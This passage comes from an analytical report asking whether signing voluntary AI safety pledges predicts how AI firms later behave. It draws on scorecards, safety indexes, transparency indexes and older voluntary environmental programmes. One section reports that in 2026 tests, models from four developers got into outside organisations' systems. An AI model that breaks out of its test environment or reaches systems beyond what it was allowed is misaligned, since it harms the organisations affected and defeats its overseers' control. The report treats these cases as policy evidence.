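Even a vague promise gives others grounds to complain when a firm falls short. The White House text lists models' ability to copy themselves among the things to test for. A year after the signing, Transformer reported that Meta didn't appear to do this. A Meta spokesperson conceded that the company didn't test for it specifically, but said it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor. Transformer also cited a whistleblower's complaint, first published in the Washington Post, that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o into a single week. Because of the pledge, readers could compare OpenAI's conduct with what it had promised the president, instead of seeing only a hurried product launch.

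Legislators can use pledges in a similar way. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note for clients, said the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" and might become a framework for later government action. California's SB 53 fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks, so a firm can later be fined for breaking a commitment that carried no penalty when the firm made it.

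The wording still matters, because specific pledges are easier to check. Transformer could get a straight answer from Meta because the text named self-replication. Meta would have said yes to a reporter who asked about something vaguer, such as whether it had empowered its trust and safety teams. Vague wording also weakens SB 53, because a regulator will struggle to prove that a firm violated a sentence beginning "we may". The law could even encourage firms to hedge more, since careful firms also want to avoid fines.

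If this reply is right, pledges can improve how firms behave, but that doesn't make the list of signatories a good guide to which firms are careful, because journalists and whistleblowers can embarrass careless and careful signatories alike. And if the embarrassment is bad enough to change what firms do, it is a penalty, so the pledge was not entirely cheap talk.

### Predictions of the cheap-talk view

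If signing has no downside and looks good, nearly every firm that gets an invitation should sign. A signature would then mean little, as in the b = 0.2 case, where nine firms in ten make the same statement. The wide range of signatories in Seoul, where American firms signed alongside Chinese and Emirati ones, fits this prediction, but the absence of Anthropic and Meta from the EU AI Pact fits it less well. Either signing that pledge had some downside for them, or they didn't care much about impressing the people who would notice.

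If pledges are cheap talk, their terms should also be vague, especially where keeping a promise would be expensive. This prediction has the most support so far, but it is also the one that careful firms would most easily satisfy.

On the signalling view, a firm keeps a promise until the cost exceeds the expected penalty for breaking it. If pledges are cheap talk, that penalty is roughly zero, so firms should do what they promised only where it is already profitable, and stop as soon as it starts costing them money. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen White House signatories reported what their models could do, which they attribute to market forces, but only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. A firm that gave up substantial revenue to keep a pledge, with no law or customer requiring it, would be strong evidence against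 the cheap-talk view.

If pledges are cheap talk, signatories should behave no better than comparable firms that didn't sign, and their conduct shouldn't change after they sign. Outsiders can check whether it changed only if they know what the firms were doing before.

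## The view that pledges serve to forestall or shape regulation

If pledges are signals or cheap talk, firms sign them to influence their reputations. Firms may also sign to influence lawmakers. In July 2023 the law firm Morrison Foerster suggested in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that the White House commitments might indicate what regulation the industry would support, or might "forestall regulation" because Congress would be in less of a hurry if companies were already behaving well.

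Forestalling regulation means pledging to make a binding law less likely or weaker, whereas regulatory capture means steering policy to serve the industry rather than the public. A firm seeking capture may lobby Congress to act, but a firm trying to forestall a law would most like Congress to do nothing.

### Making a law not worth fighting for

Campaigners have to spend money and years of work to get a law passed, and they may not bother if firms have already fixed much of the problem. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this idea in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In ordinary models of competition, an established firm keeps a rival out of its market by making entry unprofitable. In their model, firms similarly discourage the public from entering politics by treating it better than they otherwise would.

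Suppose a law would be worth 50 to campaigners and would cost them 30 to win. They would fight for it and end up 20 ahead. If firms voluntarily make improvements worth 25, the law would add only 25 more, less than the cost of the fight, so the campaigners give up. The firms have avoided the law by providing half its benefit, and the campaigners are also better off, with 25 instead of 20. Improvements worth 15 would not be enough, because the remaining 35 would still be worth fighting for.

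Maxwell and colleagues also looked at American data on toxic chemicals, using growing membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that firms released less when the threat was greater. This supports the model, though members may also put pressure on polluters directly, as customers or neighbours, even if no law is expected.

The campaigners in the example know exactly what the firms' improvements are worth, but real people may settle for much less. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. The researchers asked participants how much they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food, then described what companies might do voluntarily, and asked again. The descriptions varied in whether companies promised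 70% or 30% recycled content, and in whether all or only half of them took part.

Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed 68% of the time if companies did nothing. When every company joined a programme, the figure fell to 4% if the programme was demanding and 16% if it was undemanding. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one did.

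An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has reason to get every firm to sign an easy pledge. The AI pledges look rather like this, but a well-meaning government might also accept easy terms to get more firms to sign. People may also be harder to satisfy about AI than about packaging, especially if they hear that firms are breaking their promises.

### When a pledge is worth signing

Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 0.6 chance of passing, so its expected cost is 60. If a pledge that costs 15 to keep cuts that chance to 0.3, the law's expected cost falls to 30. Signing the pledge lowers the firm's total expected cost from 60 to 45, so the firm signs.

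Now suppose an election brings in a government that opposes regulation, and the chance of the law falls to 0.02. Even if the pledge removed that chance, it would save the firm only 2. The firm therefore drops the pledge, or stays on the list but stops doing the expensive parts, even though its managers care about safety as much as they did before the election. If firms sign for this reason, predicting their behaviour requires predicting politics, and the list of signatories won't help much with that.

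A firm also has little reason to pledge when a law is almost certain. If the pledge only cuts the chance of a law from 0.95 to 0.9, it saves an expected 5 but costs 15. Firms that pledge to forestall a law should therefore make the most effort when the law is likely but they can still prevent it.

Each firm also has a reason to leave the pledging to others, because avoiding a law benefits every firm, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Suppose there are five firms, and each signature lowers the chance of the law by 0.06. If all five sign, the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and each firm saves 30. But each firm's own signature saves it only 6, so it would rather let the others sign. If lawmakers relax only when everyone has signed, each firm has a stronger reason to sign, because a single refusal would cost every firm 30, including the one that refused. The packaging experiments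 suggest that people respond most strongly when a whole industry takes part.

### How forestalling can make firms safer

A firm that makes its models safer for selfish reasons still makes them safer. Whether the public gains overall depends on how likely the law was and how much the pledge achieves. Suppose the law would add 100 points of safety, and the pledge would add fewer points, and only if the law doesn't pass. Suppose also that the pledge cuts the law's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.3. Without the pledge, the expected gain is 60 points. With it, the law contributes an expected 30 points, and there is a 0.7 chance of getting only what the pledge adds. The pledge therefore has to add at least 43 points for the public to come out ahead.

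If the law was unlikely anyway, the pledge can do much less and still be an improvement. When the pledge cuts the law's chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.1, it needs to add only about 11% as much safety effort as the law would. If the law would never have passed, any real effort is a gain.

A pledge that costs a firm 15 could plausibly deliver 43% of the benefit of a law costing 100, if the cheapest precautions do the most good. But a pledge adds nothing if the firm only promises what it was already doing.

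Pledges can also take effect sooner than laws, though they may delay legislation. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation helps activists and hurts the firm, which self-regulates to prevent or end a boycott. With a regulator, it helps the firm and hurts activists, because the firm self-regulates to keep the regulator away.

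A government can reduce this risk by saying in advance when it will legislate. Cordes describes pacts in which European carmakers promised the European Commission they would cut emissions. Policymakers reserved the right to propose laws if the companies missed their targets or didn't make "sufficient progress". The White House commitments of 2023 set no such condition, so a firm that neglected them had no particular reason to expect a law as a result.

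### Getting the law the industry wants

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a law that companies helped to write isn't capture if it serves the public interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does.

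The strict definition is fairer to firms but harder to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named fourteen goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting competitiveness.

The economist George Stigler's classic theory of capture describes established firms that want strict rules because they keep newcomers out. Critics often accuse AI firms of wanting rules for this reason. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. That October, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Lee (2025) reported in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House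 Target*.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades.

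The interviewed experts mentioned pledges mainly when discussing agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Experts described agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other form of influence. Some worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. Experts discussed direct lobbying in 13 interviews and companies withholding or selecting information in nine. One expert said that companies share examples of their responsible conduct partly to shape lawmakers' idea of good practice.

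A former congressional staffer described how a firm could gain from having its existing practices made law. A large company that already tests its models would pay little extra to comply with a law requiring those tests, while its competitors would have to catch up. But such a law might be good for the public. The theorist Bruce Yandle used the term "Bootlegger and Baptist" for this sort of alliance, in which people who profit from a rule and people who sincerely believe in it both support it. By Wei and colleagues' definition, such an alliance is regulatory capture only if the rule is bad for the public.

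Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy was already captured. The study also can't show how often pledges influenced lawmakers, because it is based on the opinions of a small, non-random sample of experts, collected before any of the laws had taken effect.

Yew and Judge (2025) make a stronger accusation in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, comparing AI firms' safety policies to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a bigger one. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards. But when lawmakers propose binding rules, the same companies say the science of testing is too new. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in 2023, and a year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave its immaturity as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that the companies then fund research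 to develop the science, which makes voluntary testing look respectable while legislation is delayed.

The two statements can both be true. A test can be good enough for a firm to act on when it can revise the test next month, and still be too unreliable to write into a law that takes years to change. The argument is more suspicious if a firm keeps making it however much testing improves, or if it also opposes laws that let companies choose their own tests. Yew and Judge themselves say that the safety measures may work as advertised and still help firms avoid regulation.

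### Pledges as a trial run

Another reading is that pledges let legislators watch firms try out safety practices and then copy whatever works. Lawmakers in 2023 knew much less about AI models than the firms did, and a badly designed law is hard to repeal. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, in its commentary on the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step but said they "must lead towards future binding regulations".

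Something like this happened with the safety frameworks that firms had been writing voluntarily. As Gallagher (2026) describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish and follow such frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts similar obligations on signatories.

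But Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI firms' safety policies, thinks that legislators copied the weak parts too. Companies still write their own standards and mostly check their own compliance. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy it, so its more detailed policy remained voluntary. Gallagher's explanation is that legislators had to build on the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, though the result also looks like a failed trial or regulatory capture.

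People also read the White House accord of September 2026 both ways. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though the matter were settled. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the administration was considering turning the accord into laws or regulations.

### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

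Each reading implies something different about what firms and lawmakers will do:

| What happens | Forestalling | Capture | Trial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law becomes unlikely | Firms cut costly effort | Firms spend less on influencing drafts | Firms keep the practices that work |
| A bill would make the pledge binding | Firms oppose it | Firms support it if they already comply | Firms support it |
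| A bill adds outside checks | Firms oppose it | Firms oppose it or try to weaken it | Firms accept it if self-checking has failed |
| Lawmakers finally pass a law | It is late or weak | It copies firms' habits and leaves them discretion | It keeps what worked and fixes what didn't |

A firm that signed a pledge to prevent a law should oppose a bill that makes the pledge binding, so signatories' positions on such bills are a good test of forestalling. A firm might also oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, so the fairest test is a bill that stays close to what the firm already promised. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, points to the industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047, an earlier and narrow California bill. But support for a law doesn't rule out capture, since a firm may like a law that only requires what it already does. A firm's position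 on outside checks is more revealing, because they would burden even a firm that already complies.

The threat of American regulation has also changed enough to test whether firms' safety efforts change with it. The removal of Biden-era safety requirements in January 2025 reduced outside constraints on AI firms, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Platformer reported that by 2026 a new frontier model had prompted the administration to begin to reconsider. A firm trying to forestall regulation should have done less in 2025 and more once the threat returned.

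A decline in effort in 2025 would be weak evidence for forestalling by itself, because competition was also making promises more expensive to keep. If the cost of the pledge in the example rises from 15 to 35, the firm drops it even though the chance of a law is still 0.6. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it loosened its policy in 2026. If firms increased their effort again when the threat of a law returned, and competition was still as strong, forestalling would explain their behavior much better than cost.

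## Whether early signatories of the White House commitments behaved better than other firms

If signing a pledge shows that a firm is careful, the firms that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 should have behaved better since then than similar firms that signed later or not at all, but there should be no such gap if signing reveals nothing about how a firm will behave. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on how well they had kept the commitments and found a large gap. The seven firms that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

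This fits the signalling view, but nearly all the July signatories were leading AI developers and most of the September signatories weren't. Researchers have since graded some firms that never signed, which helps a little to distinguish the two explanations.

### How the researchers scored the signatories

Wang and colleagues divided the text of the eight commitments into 30 short extracts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a firm has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered the questions using only what the firms had published by the end of 2024. When a question concerned a particular model, they judged the firm on its flagship. For Microsoft, they used its own Phi-4, not the OpenAI models it also sells.

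The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%), and the whole team of four settled the rest by discussion. Two people choosing yes or no with equal probability would agree on about half the answers, so the scores contain a fair amount of judgement. A difference of one or two points between firms doesn't mean much. The gap between the July and September signatories is about seven points out of 30, which is probably too large for scoring disagreements to explain.

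The researchers were strict about detail. Apple described attacking its own models by hand and automatically, but it got no points for red-teaming because it didn't specify which risks the attacks covered. IBM hired an outside company to attack its models, but it also got no points because it published too little about that company's methods.

### What they found

No firm kept every part of the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23, Microsoft with 22, and Amazon and Meta with 20 each. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 4 (13.3%). The average was 53.3%, although the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%.

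Adding up the released answers for each group shows where the July signatories were ahead:

| Commitment | All 16 firms | July 2023 signatories | September 2023 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Guarding model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find faults | 34% | 71% | 6% |
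| Marking AI-made content | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Helping with large problems | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| All 30 questions | 53% | 69% | 45% |

Firms scored worst on guarding model weights. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all signed in July 2023, published evidence that earned any points. Wang and colleagues argue that the other firms could probably disclose more without helping thieves, since each of the three questions about weights was met by at least one firm, though some may keep quiet for security reasons.

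The low scores for rewarding outsiders are harder to excuse, because a scheme that pays people for finding faults works only if people know about it, so a firm that runs one has no reason to hide it. Of the eight September signatories, only Adobe got a point here. This is the best evidence in the scorecard that firms differ in what they do, not just in what they publish. Even so, firms with popular chatbots may need such schemes more, because many more people try to break their products.

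The researchers gave none of the firms credit for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every danger the White House listed.

### Points for promises that didn't apply

The average score for marking AI-made content was 92%, partly because of how Wang and colleagues scored it. The commitment covers images and audio. Eight firms, half the signatories, had flagship models that produced neither, and each of those firms got all four available points. Inflection got four of its eleven points this way. The other eight firms still averaged about 84%. Apple got zero because it had announced that it would label AI-made images but hadn't published evidence of doing so.

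Palantir also automatically got all three points for securing model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't build frontier models. These points explain why the paper gives two different averages for weight security. The abstract's 17% is correct if Palantir gets zero, and the results section's 22.9% is correct if it gets all three points.

The firms' overall scores contain the same confusion. The text lists Palantir at 36.7%, which is its score without the free points, but the September average of 44.6% includes them. It also lists Scale AI at 36.7%, but the average includes one more point for sharing information with other companies. The researchers' detailed notes on Scale AI don't support that point. These errors are too small to affect the comparison between the groups.

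Free points did not create the gap between the July and September signatories. The September signatories got nearly as many points for marking content as the July signatories, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Two other questions, on sharing information with other companies and on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, favour the July signatories, because membership of the Frontier Model Forum was enough to earn a point on both. Without these two questions and the four about marking content, the July signatories average 62.5% and the September signatories 37.5%, a gap of 25 percentage points, compared with 24 before.

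### Signing early or building frontier models

The six highest scorers were the six firms that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when the researchers scored them. All six signed in July 2023. The only other July signatory was Inflection, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi.

| | Frontier Model Forum members | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | Six firms, average 74.4% | Inflection, 36.7% |
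| Signed later | None | Nine firms, average 41.1% |

No leading developer on the White House list signed late, which leaves a cell in the table empty. The scorecard therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being a frontier developer. Joining the Forum probably isn't what made firms score well, since Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024. Membership is mainly a marker for firms that build the most capable models.

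Inflection is the only early signatory outside the Forum, and it scored a little worse than the average late signatory. This is only weak evidence that signing early doesn't matter outside the frontier developers, because Inflection changed so much after it signed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and what remained of the company turned to business customers. Five of the seven points Inflection earned outside the content-marking questions rest at least partly on documents from 2023. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the seven July signatories how they had kept their promises, and Wang and colleagues note that only Inflection didn't reply.

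Inflection alone can't settle whether early signing matters, but it illustrates how a pledge can lose its predictive value when the managers who made it leave. Even if Inflection signed sincerely in 2023, most of the people behind the pledge worked at Microsoft a year later.

Size doesn't explain the gap well. Apple, Nvidia and IBM were far bigger than Anthropic or OpenAI in 2023, yet they scored 13%, 50% and 53%. The kind of product seems more important. A developer whose next model might help someone make a weapon has more reason to test for that than Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. The developer would have this reason even without a pledge.

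Wang and colleagues lean towards this sort of explanation. They suggest that the July signatories did better because their business practices fitted the commitments better. This is a selection effect, in which the White House called in firms that were already doing much of what it wanted, or that would soon have done it anyway. They also considered whether the July signatories did better because they had longer to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months.

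Some of the credited actions happened before the firms signed the pledge, so signing did not cause them. Meta got both of its points for helping with large problems from a climate partnership and a teaching programme that it described in 2022. Salesforce's point for child protection was based on an industry task force described in a 2019 source. Four September signatories (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) got a point for outside red-teaming because they took part in a public contest in August 2023, the month before they signed.

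The scorecard doesn't show how many of the other points are like this. The researchers scored each firm once, at the end of 2024, and there is no score from before July 2023 to compare it with. A firm that improved its testing after signing would get the same score as one that had always tested that well.

### Grades for firms that never signed

Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so their results can't show whether signatories did better than non-signatories. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both. It is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the firms in each area from F (0) to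 A+ (4.3), weighing the indicators as they saw fit. Each firm's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

The table adds which firms signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. It also includes the grade for current harms, the area that depends most on how a firm's models perform in safety tests.

| Firm | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms |
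|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | Yes | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | No | Yes | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | No | Yes | 0.33 | F | F |

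The four firms that signed in July 2023 took the top four places. Their average is 2.07, compared with 0.62 for the three that signed only in Seoul and 0.67 for the two that signed neither pledge. These averages were calculated for this report from the institute's scores, because the institute didn't group the firms by pledge. The sample is tiny, and the small difference between the two lower groups isn't meaningful, since dropping Mistral would raise the Seoul-only average to 0.77 and reverse their order.

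The firms that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 looked safest three years later. Among firms that hadn't already signed at the White House, signing in Seoul did not predict later safety behavior at all, as the wide mix of signatories there had suggested.

Part of the result is circular, because signing earns points on the index. Five of its 37 indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including whether a firm signed the Seoul commitments or the EU's code of practice, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. All five are in the information sharing area, and the gap remains when that whole area is left out. The letter grades for the other five areas average about 1.8 for the July 2023 signatories, 0.3 for the Seoul-only firms and 0.4 for the others.

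The July signatories' scores may depend on other things they share. All four are American, while four of the other five firms are Chinese or French. The experts judged that the Chinese firms' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, not the firms' own leadership on safety. xAI is the only American firm in the index that didn't sign at the White House in July 2023, and it scored about half as high as Meta. But Elon Musk had announced xAI only nine days before the event, and it had no product yet, so we can't treat its absence as a refusal to sign.

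The index also leaves out firms that fell behind. The institute chose developers partly by how their models ranked in April 2026, so Inflection, Amazon and Microsoft don't appear. The average of 2.07 covers the July signatories that were still near the frontier or trying to reach it.

The experts' own views could also have helped some firms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a firm's leaders publicly acknowledge such risks. Anthropic's do, while Mistral's tend to play them down. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises firms like itself that release their models' weights, because their customers add their own safety controls. This is a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't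 explain the whole gap, since xAI also failed.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's record weakens the claim that early signing predicts good behaviour. Its overall score is closer to Z.ai's than to Google DeepMind's. For current harms it got a D−, lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, although Alibaba signed neither pledge. The Future of Life Institute describes this area as covering demonstrated outcomes instead of commitments or processes, including results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, major incidents and military work. Meta does better in areas that depend more on policies and documents, as we'd expect if signing predicts paperwork more reliably than results.

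In the previous edition, from winter 2025, xAI, which never signed at the White House, ranked fourth, while Meta, a July 2023 signatory, ranked sixth. Meta then rose to fourth, partly because it published a fuller safety framework, and xAI fell to seventh. If an early signature reveals a lasting trait of the firm, as the signalling view holds, the rankings shouldn't change this much within about half a year unless they are very noisy, in which case they are weak evidence about the trait too.

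### A measure on which the early signatories don't lead

A firm's care about safety is supposed to extend beyond the subjects its pledge mentions, for example to openness about how it builds its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 items, ranging from the data and computing power that go into a model to its risks, its uses and the firm's protections for whistleblowers. Klyman and another of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House scorecard.

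In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM, a September 2023 signatory, scored 95 out of 100, the highest score since the index began in 2023. The next two firms, Writer and AI21 Labs, never signed the White House commitments. The five July 2023 signatories in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* puts Meta at 31, one point below DeepSeek.

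The published scores and averages imply that the five July 2023 signatories averaged about 38, while the seven firms that never signed at the White House averaged about 35. The gap is much smaller than in the other two measures, and the non-signatories' scores varied widely. AI21 Labs scored 66, nearly five times as much as xAI. Knowing that a firm signed in July 2023 would have helped predict that it wasn't at the bottom, but not much else.

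Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to be unusually open. Someone who thinks pledges are just talk would expect much the same, that firms do enough to avoid embarrassment and then stop. But this needn't mean the firms are careless about danger. OpenAI and Anthropic each got at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, and firms have competitive and legal reasons, largely unrelated to safety, not to publish training data.

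At the end of 2024, IBM got no points on the White House scorecard for testing its models, guarding their weights or rewarding outsiders who find faults. A year later it met at least 95 of the 100 items in the transparency index, which include measures against model theft, outside evaluation of risks, and a bug bounty that covers AI. IBM may have started doing these things in 2025. But the index's researchers had also sent firms a list of questions, and IBM replied. Some of its zeros on the White House scorecard may have been for work that nobody had asked it to describe.

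The July 2023 signatories were more willing than later ones to answer such questions. Wan and colleagues name six July signatories that they contacted. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI sent reports, and Microsoft declined. Anthropic didn't send one, but the researchers scored it from public documents. Of the six later signatories they name, only IBM sent a report. Adobe, Apple, Cohere and Nvidia declined, and Stability AI didn't respond. One unidentified firm told the researchers that its team was too busy. IBM's score of 95 is therefore weak evidence about September signatories as a group, since the firms that might have lowered their average stayed out of the index.

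The early signatories' scores also fell over time. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made many of the others stricter, so the lower scores alone don't show that the firms became more secretive. The changes in rank are more informative. Among the six firms scored in all three editions, Meta came first and OpenAI second in October 2023, three months after they signed. In 2025, OpenAI came fifth and Meta last. AI21 Labs, the only one of the six that never signed, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

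A smaller study also favours the early signatories. In early 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported on thirty AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing software with limited supervision. Only four agents had their own system card, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made all four. But the researchers also found that, outside China, almost all the agents run on models from these three firms. The firms that signed early and disclosed more are again the firms at the frontier.

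### Why accidents during testing can't rank firms

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each reported that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. All four signed the commitments in July 2023, so a simple count of accidents would make the early signatories look like the most dangerous firms.

Counting escapes during hacking tests would be a misleading way to compare firms, because a firm can have this kind of accident only if its models are good at hacking and it tests them on hacking. Suppose one firm runs 1,000 such tests and its model escapes in five. A second firm has the same careless setup but runs only 100 tests, so it would expect about one escape in every two rounds of 100. A third runs no tests and so has no escapes, but it knows the least about what its models can do. A fair comparison would need to account for how many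 tests each firm ran, how capable its models were, and how hard it looked for escapes afterwards.

The count also depends on how willing each firm is to admit its escapes. The AI Safety Index grades don't reflect these cases, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the firms reported them. The next edition's grades will also be hard to interpret, because one indicator rewards firms for reporting serious incidents and another assesses each firm's record of publicly known incidents. The same honest report could therefore raise a firm's grade in one area and lower it in another.

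## Whether early joiners kept their word in older voluntary programmes

There are too few AI firms, and too much of the evidence about them comes from the firms themselves, to settle whether signing a pledge early predicts later behaviour on safety. Other industries have decades of experience with voluntary promises. In some of them, American law already required companies to report the pollution they had promised to cut, so researchers could compare many joiners and non-joiners without relying on what either group said about itself.

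### Electric utilities and the Climate Challenge

In 1993 President Clinton committed the United States to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was considering a system of tradable emission permits, which worried electric utilities because they were among the largest emitters. Their trade associations negotiated a voluntary alternative with the Department of Energy, and the two sides signed the Climate Challenge programme in April 1994. Each utility that joined agreed to reduce, avoid or sequester emissions and to report its progress every year.

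Under the programme's lenient terms, utilities chose their own targets, faced no penalties from the department for missing them, and could leave at any time. The department said on its website that a successful voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". By 2000 the programme had 124 signed agreements.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities, which generated about 61% of the electricity produced by American utilities. They counted the 62 that signed at an official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners. Another 21 signed between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined. Unlike the late joiners, the early ones had helped negotiate the rules over the year before the ceremony.

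The researchers measured each utility's results by dividing its carbon dioxide emissions by the electricity it generated, so a utility couldn't improve its score just by selling less power. They used emissions reported by the Environmental Protection Agency and followed this figure from 1996 to 2000.

The researchers also had to deal with the selection effect. A utility that had already decided to close a coal plant might sign because the promise would be easy to keep. So they first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, given traits such as its size, earlier spending on pollution controls and the politics of its state. Then they tested whether those estimated probabilities, instead of actual membership, explained emissions. A private plan to close a plant isn't among the traits, so it should have less influence on the result.

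Members as a group did not have significantly lower emissions than the utilities that stayed out. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than non-members, by an estimated 0.49 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (margin of error about 0.13 to 0.84), but late joiners were no different from non-members.

The size of that gap is doubtful. In the paper's example, a utility's emissions fall from 0.69 tons to 0.204, a drop of 70%, but the stated decrease is 14.1%. The equation also models the level of emissions rather than each utility's change since joining, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone signed. And the correction for selection works only if traits such as a state's politics affect emissions solely through the decision to join. A state with green politicians may well push its utilities to cut emissions in other ways. The researchers controlled for state rules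 on renewable energy and disclosure, but other relevant rules may exist.

### Why the early utilities did better

Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They spent more on dealing with regulators and had already spent more on air pollution controls. They were also more often members of the trade association and among the four biggest sellers in their state. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that these utilities expected regulators and campaigners to check on them, and needed real cuts to make a voluntary approach look credible.

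The late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than both the early joiners and the utilities that never joined, but they still had a reason to sign. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly for failing to join. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had already pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised at the 1992 Earth Summit. A utility that signed after that could avoid looking like a laggard, and could assume that nobody would notice if it contributed little.

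This is better evidence that firms sign to forestall a law than that signing reveals a careful firm. The utilities that joined early had the most to lose from a climate law, and they made an effort while one seemed possible. In the signalling model, they were also more likely to be caught if they broke their word. Under both explanations, a signature can predict behaviour, but only while the pressure continues.

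### Chemical plants that joined and did no better

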